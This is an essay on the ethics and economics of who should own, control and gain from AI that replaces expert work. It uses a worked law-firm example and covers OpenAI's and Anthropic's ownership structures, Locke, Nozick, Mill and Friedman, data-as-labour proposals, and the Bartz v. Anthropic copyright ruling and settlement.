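# Who Should Own, Control and Gain from AI That Replaces Expert Work

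## What is owned, who owns it and who is replaced

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI systems that review contracts, translate, write software, analyse accounts and carry out scientific research. Until recently, anyone who wanted such work done had to pay a person who had spent years learning to do it. Now a customer can often pay one of these companies instead. The customer usually saves money and the company usually earns some, while people who do this work may lose jobs or fees, and newcomers may lose the chance of a first job in the field.

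AI adds a difficulty to the old dispute over machines and livelihoods, because the systems acquired their abilities from recorded human work, some of it by the people they now replace. The dispute also concerns a small number of owners. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) describes a private ownership model in which boards, managers, engineers and, nominally, shareholders decide what kind of AI to build, and the revenue goes to the companies and the people behind them. Citizens can react to those decisions or try to limit them through regulation, but they do not make them.

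Expert labour is paid work that depends on knowledge or judgement acquired through long training or practice. It includes the work of a patent lawyer and that of a translator who learned on the job without a degree. The boundary is fuzzy, and AI moves it, because a job may need much less training once a system does the hard part.

A developer is a company that builds and owns an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's system in its own work, and it often employs the people the system replaces. The client buys what the deployer produces. Displaced workers, including people who were never hired, lose work, pay or prospects because a system does the task. One party can have several of these roles. A company that used to send its contracts to a law firm and now runs them through an AI system is both client and deployer, and it never employed the lawyers who lose the business.

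### A law firm and ten reviewers

Take a firm that pays ten document reviewers $100,000 each. They read the files in a lawsuit and decide which ones bear on the case and which ones the firm may keep confidential. The firm then licenses an AI system for $300,000 a year, keeps two reviewers to check its output and dismisses the other eight. Serving this one customer costs the developer $200,000 in computing. The yearly changes are these:

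| Party | Change per year |
|---|---|
| The eight displaced reviewers | −$800,000 |
| The firm or its clients | +$500,000 |
| The developer, after paying for computing | +$100,000 |
| Suppliers of computing | +$200,000 |

The column sums to zero because it tracks only money, which moves from workers to everyone else. It leaves out the gains, meaning the value created when a system does work better or more cheaply. The review used to take $1,000,000 worth of people's time. It now takes $200,000 worth of people's time and $200,000 worth of computing, so the gains are $600,000. The payment for computing is mostly a cost, but if chip sellers charge far more than their chips cost to make, some of it is also a gain.

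The gains are therefore $200,000 a year smaller than the loss, so even if the firm and the developer gave the eight everything they had gained, the eight would still fall short of their old pay.

The effect on the economy therefore depends on whether the eight find new work and what it pays. If they find jobs at $75,000 each, they earn $600,000 between them, their loss shrinks to $200,000, and the economy is $400,000 better off. If they find nothing, the same documents get reviewed and the firm and the developer are richer, but the economy is $200,000 worse off because it now uses computing for a job that eight idle people could have done. The economy breaks even if they earn $25,000 each. This rough accounting assumes that free time is worthless, that wages fairly measure what work is worth, and that the system reviews documents as well as the people did.

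The firm keeps the $500,000 if it can go on charging its old fees, but the clients get it if they can bargain the fees down. The developer's $100,000 is what remains after it pays for this customer's computing. It is not profit in the ordinary sense, because the developer still has to use it to pay for research, staff and the training of the next model.

### What a developer owns

Nobody can own AI in the broadest sense because, as Furendal points out, it is a set of mathematical and statistical methods. People can own only particular things built with those methods. The most important of these here is a model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. Furendal's example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that is arguably the company's property and that the company can license as it sees fit. Ownership is only arguable because a developer's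 control over its weights depends largely on nobody else having a copy.

Lawyers and philosophers commonly treat ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold: to use a thing, exclude others from it, license it, take the income from it and sell it. A developer that keeps a model's weights private holds all of these rights over them. It can run the model for its own purposes, refuse to let anyone copy it, charge for its use, and sell the weights or the company that holds them.

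The developer licenses access to the model, so the law firm in the example never receives the weights. Its staff send documents to computers that the developer runs or rents, and get back a judgement on each one. The terms of use are a contract that sets out what the firm may do with the system and when the developer may cut it off. The firm therefore has a right of use for as long as it pays and keeps to the terms, but little else from the bundle of rights. It cannot resell the model or stop the developer from licensing the same system to a rival.

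The developer has no direct power over the reviewers' jobs. The firm's partners, as the employer, dismiss the eight, though they could have kept all ten and taken on more cases. The developer influences the jobs indirectly, through its price, its terms and its choice of customers.

Some developers publish their models' weights and so give up the right to exclude others from using them. When Furendal wrote in 2024, a majority of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) were openly available, though the most prominent were not. If the law firm could run an equally good open model on rented computers for $200,000, the developer's $100,000 would stay with the firm or its clients, but the eight reviewers would lose just as much. In this case, ownership of the model determines who gets one dollar in eight and does not change what happens to the workers, though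 people arguing about ownership often assume that it does.

Every owner's bundle of rights has limits. Tax law, in Furendal's account, already gives the state a right to part of the profit from property, and safety law forbids factory owners to use machines in certain dangerous ways. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of a developer's rights to limit, and few proposals would take away all of them.

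### Who owns the developers

Company ownership also consists of two separable rights, a claim on profits and a say in decisions. Furendal notes that in large listed companies the shares may be widely spread while managers hold the real control, and that founders sometimes keep a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone further by giving a say to bodies meant to guard a public purpose.

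OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that business has been a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the restructuring, as The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reported. The Foundation received 26 percent and a warrant, a right to further shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. Because 26 percent is not a majority, the Foundation's control must rest on special rights in the company's structure.

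Those percentages are out of date. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest $110 billion in the company at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. On those terms alone, the three would own about 13 percent, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to less than 23.

Critics thought the Foundation had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarises a post in which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. The disagreement is also about profits above the ceiling that the old structure put on investors' returns. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, the nonprofit went from having around 2 percent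 of the equity and a right to all profits above the ceiling to having 26 percent, the warrant and no such right. The new stake is worth much more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary very large company, but the old one would have been worth more if AI ends up doing a large part of the world's paid work, which is the case that matters most to displaced experts.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights. Its grants for the year were about $41 million, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of holdings (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, since the restructuring was only two months old by then.

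Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, when, as Anthropic (2026) announced, its first public offering closed at $83 a share. It too is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
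| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Buyers of ordinary shares can share in profits but get almost no say. They "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter," according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At that ratio, the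 co-founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, yet they hold just over half of the general vote. Their voting share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Employees must own ordinary shares to have a claim on profits, because Class E shares carry none.

The largest outside stakes belong to companies that also sell computing to Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent after the offering. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time, and five of those seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. So if the law firm's system came from Anthropic, some of the same companies could collect part of the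 $200,000 for computing and also have a claim on any profit left from the $100,000 margin.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake, and they choose their own successors by majority vote. There were four trustees at the time of the offering: a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. It is uncertain how much they could do against the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left.

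Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Eight dismissed reviewers might well count among those people, but the duty gives them no vote. Money that a developer volunteers doesn't give them one either. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promises in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to financially back a policy framework on job displacement.

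### Four questions about the same case

People who object to what happened at the law firm may be objecting to quite different things.

Some of them mean that the wrong people are keeping the $600,000. They are asking who is entitled to the gains, based on what each party made, owned, risked or agreed to. The developer built the system, and the firm agreed to pay for it. Contributors, whose writing, code, images or paid instruction went into training, supplied material the system needs to work. The reviewers may be among these contributors. The answer depends on how the gains came about.

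Someone can believe that every contract was honest and that nobody wronged the reviewers, and still think that the resulting distribution is unfair and that society should not let a technology's benefits be concentrated in this way. The usual remedies are taxes and wider ownership, which need not compensate people in proportion to their losses. They might give nothing to a reviewer with a rich spouse and something to a cleaner who never worked with legal documents.

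If displaced workers are owed a debt, it must be clear who owes it, to whom, and for what loss. There are several possible debtors. The firm dismissed the eight reviewers, the developer made that possible, the clients may have kept part of the saving, and the public allows such dismissals. The size of the debt is also hard to set, because the loss can exceed the gains. If the firm had instead gone from ten reviewers to two by not replacing people who retired, the same sums would end up in the same places, but the people who lost out would be law graduates who found jobs a little scarcer, and nobody could list them by name.

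Who should decide how the system is used is a separate question. Furendal distinguishes reasons of justice, which concern who gets the value, from reasons of democracy, which concern who steers the technology. In the example, paying the eight their old salaries for life might settle what the firm owed them. It would not settle whether a person must read a document before the firm hands it to the other side, whether a client may keep its files out of the system, or how fast other firms should follow. At present the firm's partners decide some of this, and the developer decides some through its terms of use.

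## The view that owners are entitled to the gains

People who hold this view can admit that the eight reviewers have lost a great deal, but they deny that the loss gives the reviewers a claim on anyone's money. The developer raised its capital from investors who could have lost it, hired engineers who agreed to their pay, and built a system that nobody had to buy. The law firm decided that the system was worth $300,000 a year and paid for it out of its own income. On this view, if each step was honest, the developer may keep its $100,000 and the firm may keep whatever part of the $500,000 its clients don't bargain away, however unequal the result.

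American commentators made this case for the AI companies in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest ones, payable in shares to a public fund. His office argued in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, replied that everything anyone makes draws on earlier human knowledge, including Sanders's three houses, and that this doesn't entitle other people to take one of them. Sanders had cited the public funds of Norway and Alaska as models. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that those funds grew from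 oil and minerals that the government already owned or controlled.

Other defenders argue that owners should keep the gains because everyone benefits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) cites an 11 percent rise over a year in the average 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, and adds that AI helps doctors find breast cancer earlier. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* warns that the bill would deter innovation. The retirement figure is weak evidence, since balances grow when people pay in as well as when shares rise, and a dismissed reviewer may have to spend the account. On this argument, owners should also keep only as much as it takes to keep the benefits coming, and the state may tax the rest. Someone who thinks the gains simply belong to the owners is making a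 different argument, and needs to explain how people come to own things.

### Labour, and what it leaves for others

The usual starting point is John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke assumes that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and asks how one person could come to own a piece of it without everyone's consent. He argues that each of us owns our own person and therefore our own labour, so someone who gathers acorns under an oak makes them his by joining his labour to something unowned. If he had needed the consent of all mankind first, he would have starved. Locke adds that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils, and that there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others". Philosophers call the second condition the Lockean proviso. Where it holds, one person's taking leaves other people no worse off, just as nobody can complain that a stranger drank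 from a river when the whole river is still there.

Recorded human work fits Locke's example of drinking from a river better than land does. A developer that trains a model on a million court opinions leaves every opinion available to law students and rival developers. The reviewers have lost buyers for their labour, but the proviso concerns the materials left for others to use.

Locke even thought people who enclose land were benefactors. If ten enclosed acres yield as much as a hundred acres of common, the encloser in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. The law firm's system does something similar, since the time it frees is worth more than the computing it uses. But the comparison fails for the reviewers, because anyone can farm the ninety acres, while a reviewer's freed time earns him something only if somebody will pay for it.

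It is also unclear whose labour gives the developer its title. Shareholders did none of the work on the system, but Locke counts the turf his servant cuts as his own, so on his view an employer can own what paid engineers produce. The people who wrote the opinions, contracts and forum posts used to train the system never worked for the developer. Their writing was already the product of labour, unlike the wild acorns in Locke's example, so the claim that contributors should get a share appeals even to people who think as Locke did. He also held that where a country has kept land common by law, nobody may enclose it without the other commoners' consent. The developer's title therefore depends a good deal on whether recorded knowledge is more like a wilderness or a parish common.

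For displaced experts, the bigger difficulty is that Locke relied on a natural limit. One man could never work all the land, so his neighbour could always find a plot as good. (He thought that people had later consented to larger holdings by agreeing to use money.) An AI system has no such limit. Once trained, it can review documents for every firm in the country at once, so a displaced reviewer can't find the same work elsewhere. This removes Locke's reason for thinking that appropriation would never harm anyone, though it doesn't violate the proviso as he wrote it.

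### Nozick's baseline

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) gave the view its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. In his theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when no one owned it, what others voluntarily gave or sold them, and what they receive to correct an earlier injustice. A distribution is just if every holding in it is just, whatever the overall pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his famous example. Suppose everyone holds a fair share, by whatever standard you like, and a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer than the standard allows, but it is hard to see where injustice could have entered, since the starting point was fair and every payment was voluntary. Nozick argues that third parties had no claim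 on the fans' money before the game, so they have no claim on it once it is Chamberlain's.

The reviewers are third parties in this sense. The firm paid them the wages they were owed for their work, and they had no claim on the rest of its income. On this reasoning, they gain no claim to that income when the firm spends it on software.

John Rawls answered that justice applies to the rules of the whole economy, including taxes. If the tax is known in advance, Chamberlain was entitled only to what remained after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply, on Nozick's behalf, that a state trying to maintain any pattern of distribution will have to keep changing the rules as the economy changes, breaking its own promises each time. That seems right about sudden changes but much less persuasive about ordinary taxes. It counts more against a one-time levy on half of a company's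 stock than against a permanent, foreseeable tax on AI profits, which Rawls's answer covers easily.

The Chamberlain argument works only if the first owners acquired their property justly. To judge whether they did, Nozick adopts a weakened form of Locke's proviso. Appropriating something gives no permanent title if it leaves people who can no longer use the thing worse off, unless the owner compensates them. A person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and neither may the owner of one of several water holes if all the others dry up. Nozick compares people's position with how they would fare if things had stayed unowned. He calls that baseline so low that the question of violating the proviso comes up only in a catastrophe or on a desert island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never spelled the baseline out.

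His example of a medical researcher shows how much this permits. The researcher makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. He controls the whole supply of something people need to stay alive, but he does no injustice, because patients who can't meet his terms are no worse off than if he had never made the drug, and anyone else can still buy the chemicals. A developer can make the same argument about a model. The parallel is a little strained, because developers need advanced chips as well as text, and Furendal describes bottlenecks in chip production. But the reviewers didn't lose their work because of a chip shortage.

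The example applies to customers who can't afford the system, but not to the reviewers, who never wanted to buy it and would have been better off if it didn't exist. They are more like the nurses who used to care for the patients that the drug now cures. Nozick says separately that the proviso does not cover the harm I do to a seller when I acquire materials, make some of what he sells and compete with him. He doesn't argue for this exclusion there, but an obvious reason is that without it, every new baker would owe money to the existing ones.

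Whether a developer leaves displaced experts worse off depends on the comparison. A reviewer whose pay falls from $100,000 to $75,000 has lost $25,000 compared with last year. Compared with a world in which nobody built such systems, he has lost the same amount, minus whatever AI saves him elsewhere. If only this developer had never existed, he would probably have lost his job anyway, because a rival would have sold the firm something similar. And he, like almost everyone in a rich country, is far better off than he would be in a world where nobody had ever owned anything.

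Defenders who say that developers leave nobody worse off need one of the last two comparisons, and neither is the one a displaced person has in mind. The argument from rivals is the more suspect, since each developer can use it to blame the others even though together they cause the whole loss. Nozick's comparison is at least principled, because his proviso concerns only what appropriation took away from people. It tests whether the owner has a good title, and a reviewer can accept that the owner does and still think that he himself has lost out badly.

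Nozick's reasoning supports owners less strongly on patents. He thinks a patent should last only about as long as others would have taken to make the invention independently, and that anyone who does so should be free to use it. That period is short when several companies are close to making the same invention. In practice, developers depend more on secrecy and contracts because they probably own no rights over their models or the output, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper. Nozick could defend secrecy more easily than a patent, because secrecy doesn't stop others from training their own models.

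### Harming a competitor and wronging one

Harming people means making them worse off, while wronging them means violating their rights. A lawyer who opens a better office across the street from another lawyer harms her without wronging her. If he steals her files, he wrongs her even if she never loses a client. The defenders' case depends on the claim that AI harms experts without wronging them.

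John Stuart Mill gives the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss and wasted effort. Society recognizes no legal or moral right of the losers to be spared, and intervenes only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. A government that does spare the losers protects incumbents. The blogger loveatarian, in *AI and the Labor Market*, recalls that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared for the hand-knitters.

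Mill's reason is that people in general do better when they can pursue their aims undeterred by the losses of rivals, not that the winner has a sacred right to the prize. He calls trade "a social act" that falls in principle within society's jurisdiction, and says that free trade rests on different grounds from individual liberty. In his view, restrictions on trade are wrong only because they don't work. So a follower of Mill can't object to a tax or limit on AI companies as a violation of their freedom, and has to show that it would make things worse. At the law firm, the economy gains from the change only if the eight find new work that pays enough. Mill is defending a general practice, so one bad case wouldn't refute him, but many would undermine his reason for it. He also doesn't rule out helping the losers afterwards.

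Mill's examination candidates each bring their own work, but the winner in a market may have built his product from the loser's. Suppose that the law firm's system learned from thousands of documents that the ten reviewers had marked up over the years. Learning from people and then outcompeting them can't be a wrong in itself, since nobody would say that a junior lawyer wronged the reviewers if he learned by watching them and then set up a rival service. If a rival had stolen the marked files, he would have wronged whoever owned them. The realistic case is less clear. The firm probably owns the files under the reviewers' contracts and may lawfully pass them to the developer. But if it had told the reviewers that the marking was only for the lawsuit, they could fairly call this treachery, which is one of the means of success that Mill rules out.

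So Mill's rule still holds, but whether it favors the developer depends on how the developer got its material. Using the rule to excuse everything that was lawful and open raises a further problem. The junior lawyer needs years to learn the job and can then serve only a few clients. People who published or shared their work accepted that human rivals might learn from it, but it is doubtful that they accepted a rival that could learn from all of them at once and then work for everyone. The disagreement is over whether that difference creates a right or only makes the harm larger, and Mill's text doesn't settle it.

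A Lawfare article that opposes using copyright against AI training grants that creators helped to build the models. It argues that copyright routinely permits this kind of unfairness because its purpose is to encourage new ideas. That is a reasonable account of the law, but developers who rely on it must accept that any legal protection for their own models would also exist only as an incentive.

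### What managers may do with the owners' money

In his New York Times essay *A Friedman doctrine*, Milton Friedman (1970) takes the owners' rights for granted and asks what their managers should do. He argues that a corporate executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who hires less qualified workers to reduce poverty, or holds prices down to fight inflation, is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or other employees. In effect, he taxes them and decides how to spend the proceeds, though he was neither elected to do so nor trained to know which spending would help. By this argument, an AI developer's chief executive should not charge law firms extra to support the workers those firms dismiss.

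The argument leaves open whether displaced workers should get anything. Friedman objects to managers taxing people without a political process, but he accepts that taxation through such a process is a proper function of government. Someone could accept his whole argument and still vote for a tax on AI profits.

It also doesn't apply to everyone in the story. The law firm's partners own the firm, and Friedman says that a proprietor who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending his own money and has every right to. The partners therefore can't tell the eight that they have no choice. Friedman also allows that owners may set up a corporation for some purpose other than profit, such as a hospital. People who invest in a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, have accepted an aim besides profit, so a manager there who gives weight to displaced workers is arguably doing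 what the owners agreed to. But such a company loses the clear test of performance that Friedman valued, since nobody can say exactly how much weight is enough.

Someone can believe that the state may not force the partners to help and still believe that they ought to. According to *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Nozick rejects the idea that all obligations to other people are enforceable.

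### A libertarian case for displaced workers

The philosopher Howard Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that even strict followers of Nozick must support political action for workers whom automation displaces. He wrote mainly about blue-collar workers, though he expected automation to take over parts of lawyers' jobs later.

Nye's first argument is about past injustice. If a thief steals an orphan's inheritance and adds it to the trust fund of his own unwitting son, we should surely take the money back rather than let the orphan die in poverty. Nye thinks most workers now at risk of destitution would not be if nobody had enslaved their ancestors, fenced off their commons or stolen their land. He adds that taxpayers funded much AI research. Strict libertarians regard taxes for anything beyond a minimal state as theft, so they should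 agree that the workers who paid them have a claim to restitution.

He also offers his own version of the proviso. Five shipwrecked people swim towards an island. Bill gets there first, claims all of it, and lets the others ashore only if they accept terrible terms, such as becoming his slaves. Bill plainly has no right to do this. Nye concludes that people who can easily save others from destitution must do so if their own wealth traces back to an acquisition that didn't leave those others enough, and he puts the high earners who have gained most from AI in that position. (His remaining argument is that libertarians must let the state prevent climate harm, and that a programme of green investment would create jobs along the way. That would do little for a patent lawyer.)

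A libertarian can reply that Bill took an island the others needed and would otherwise have reached, whereas the developer took nothing the reviewers would otherwise have had. The reviewers lack buyers, and Nozick explicitly excludes that kind of loss. The libertarian can add that most displaced experts are far from destitute, so Nye's principle would give nothing to a reviewer who now earns $75,000. If the taxpayers' claim is good, it belongs to everyone who paid the taxes, and the obvious debtor is the government that collected them.

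The argument from history is harder to dismiss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, libertarians might leave past injustices uncorrected where nobody can trace who gained from which. But Nozick himself suggested that rough payments between whole classes of people might be the best available remedy. Such payments would help displaced experts less than it seems, because they would compensate people for wrongs done to their ancestors and not for losing work to AI. A displaced translator whose family grew rich on slave labour might have to pay instead of receiving money.

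I think the reply works for the law firm but fails in a more extreme case, which Nozick touches on in a footnote. The French socialist Fourier had argued that because civilisation took away everyone's freedom to hunt and gather, it owed everyone a guaranteed minimum. Nozick thought this too strong, but he agreed that anyone for whom civilisation was a net loss should be compensated. Suppose that AI comes to do nearly all paid work, and a person with no savings or shares can no longer earn enough to live on. He can't live off the land, because somebody owns it. Private property has left him below even Nozick's very low baseline. Owners would keep their property but would owe him compensation, and the debt would fall on owners in general, not only on developers.

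Libertarians can't treat this as a minor exception, because Nozick's support for private property is conditional on the proviso, according to Natural Rights Libertarian, a blog by one of his defenders. They can argue that the sum would be small, perhaps no more than a forager's living, and that the case will never arise. Nozick predicted that free markets would not violate the proviso, but he was writing in 1974, when most people could live by selling their labour.

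### What owners must still do if the view is right

Every version of the view forbids fraud. The firm may not bill clients for human review when a system did the work, and the developer may not sell the system by making false claims about its accuracy. Payments obtained in either way are not voluntary in the sense the Chamberlain argument requires, so the recipient is not entitled to the money.

The rule against theft is more awkward for developers, because it applies to the material used to train the model. Copyhype, a copyright blog, quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who argues that markets depend on secure property rights, including rights in intangible goods that cost much more to invent than to copy. The blog concludes that AI companies should have to negotiate for the material they train on, even if that is difficult at the scale they want. Someone who calls a tax on AI stock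 confiscation, as the Washington Examiner does, can hardly object to that standard. If contributors do have property rights in their work, then under Nozick's theory a developer that took it without permission owes them redress, even if its later sales are honest.

Defenders of the owners' claim disagree about monopoly. Elrick and Thies note that Friedman's full sentence about increasing profits requires a business to stay within the rules of the game, meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud, a condition missing from his essay's famous headline. Mill would leave sellers free only because buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. If one developer bought up or shut out its rivals, it could raise the law firm's price from $300,000 to almost $800,000, the amount the firm saves in wages, and so take nearly all of the $600,000 in gains. Neither Friedman's argument nor Mill's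 justifies the extra money. Nozick's mostly would, provided that the developer used no force or fraud, because the firm could always go back to paying ten people to read the documents.

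## The view that those who supplied the knowledge are owed a share

Some people think that developers owe a share of the gains to everyone whose recorded work went into their systems, whether or not anybody broke a rule. This goes further than the claim that a developer owes something to people whose work it stole, which even a strict defender of property can accept. The document-review system would not work without the filings, contracts and legal handbooks that lawyers wrote over many years, so the developer's $100,000 depends on those lawyers as well as on its own engineers.

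### How recorded work becomes something to sell

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. To train one, a developer collects an enormous number of documents and breaks them into tokens, short sequences of characters represented as numbers. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to reflect how an indemnity clause is usually worded, or what a lawyer's confidential advice to a client looks like. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks, often by paying people to write good answers and grade the model's attempts.

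Once trained, the model can run without the documents or the graders. A handbook on confidential documents used to help one reader at a time, and the reader still had to do the work. After training a model on that handbook and thousands like it, the developer can sell the work itself to any number of firms at once.

Anthropic came to value books with "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The company could have trained its models without books, but it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples of writing, and computing.

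People supplied this knowledge on very different terms. Authors wrote books, articles and code for human readers, and developers copied their work, so authors can complain that nobody asked permission. Members of the public left forum posts and browsing records, and they also inherited the language, law and science recorded in all these documents. They can complain that developers treated a shared inheritance as free material. Professionals accepted payment to write tasks, grade answers or demonstrate their work, and they can complain that it was too low.

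### Paying each contributor

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by the economists Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, is the best-known argument that individuals are owed a share. They object that technology companies treat data as a by-product of people's activity that belongs to whoever collects it. The economists propose treating it as work, for which people could bargain and be paid.

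A good argument for this view is that Anthropic would otherwise have paid staff writers to do work that book authors had already done. It seems odd that the staff writers would have received wages and the authors nothing. A developer can answer that the staff writers would not have written without a wage, whereas the books already existed. But people may still charge for the use of something they have already made, as someone who has built a house may charge rent for it.

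Licensing is the obvious way to pay people who supplied the knowledge. Furendal thinks it is fairly easy when a developer has used something that a person made deliberately. His example is Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose carefully described pictures influenced image generators so much that users noticed the generators imitating his style. To train a video generator, Adobe has bought short videos of people walking or opening doors. Such schemes would change developers' costs but not who owns AI.

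The sums would be tiny for most people. Furendal reports that people who sell their personal data through companies set up for the purpose mostly earn between $5 and $15 a month. He says one person's data are practically worthless and become valuable only in large collections.

The objection that each document is worth nothing, because the model works just as well without it, is weaker than it looks. A developer that removed every document would have nothing to sell. A very large factory can also do without any single worker, and nobody concludes that its workforce should go unpaid. But because each document can be left out, contributors can't bargain well one at a time. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), accordingly recommends collective licensing, in which one body collects royalties for many authors and shares them out.

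Collective bargaining raises the total but doesn't make anyone's share large. Suppose a thousand firms each pay $300,000 a year for the review system and the developer gives 10 percent, or $30 million, to the people who wrote the documents used to build it. If there are a million documents, that comes to $30 a year for each. A reviewer who wrote ten of them gets $300 a year, but he loses $25,000 a year if his next job pays $75,000. If the developer instead divided the $30 million among the 8,000 reviewers those firms displaced, each would get $3,750. Paying for contributions spreads the money over everyone who wrote something, while the losses fall on a few people, some of whom wrote nothing.

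Payment also goes to whoever holds the rights, who may not be the person who did the work. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers have answered each other's questions since 2008, sold AI developers access to its archive. When contributors complained, the company pointed to terms of use that made their answers its property. Furendal thinks the contributors could reasonably reply that they had accepted the terms without knowing that anyone would use their answers this way.

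Books present the reverse problem. Meta, the owner of Facebook, at first tried to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the necessary rights and that no organisation existed to license them on the authors' behalf, according to the same court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in a suit by thirteen authors. Meta was forecasting between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years, so $100 million was about one dollar in every 4,600 of even the lowest forecast.

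### What the court held in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had built a permanent library of books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from collections it knew were pirated. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It trained its Claude models on sets of books selected from this library.

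In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on whether this was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, and Alsup weighed them separately for each use. U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, an official summary, gives these results:

| Factor | Training the models | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
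| Purpose of the copying | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the works | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the works' market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. He still ruled that the training was fair use, because it served a very different purpose from the books and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing copies. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's pirated library, even though some of the books in it were later used for training.

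His ruling is strange from a contributor's point of view. An author had a strong claim if Anthropic pirated the book but none if it bought and scanned a second-hand copy, although the model may have learned just as much from that copy and a second-hand sale normally pays the author nothing. Under the ruling, Anthropic could be liable for how it got its copies but owed authors nothing for what it learned from them.

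The parties settled in August 2025, before a trial over the piracy. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, or about $3,100 each before costs. That is roughly four times the usual legal minimum of $750 a work. If a jury had found wilful infringement and awarded the maximum of $150,000 for every work, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion.

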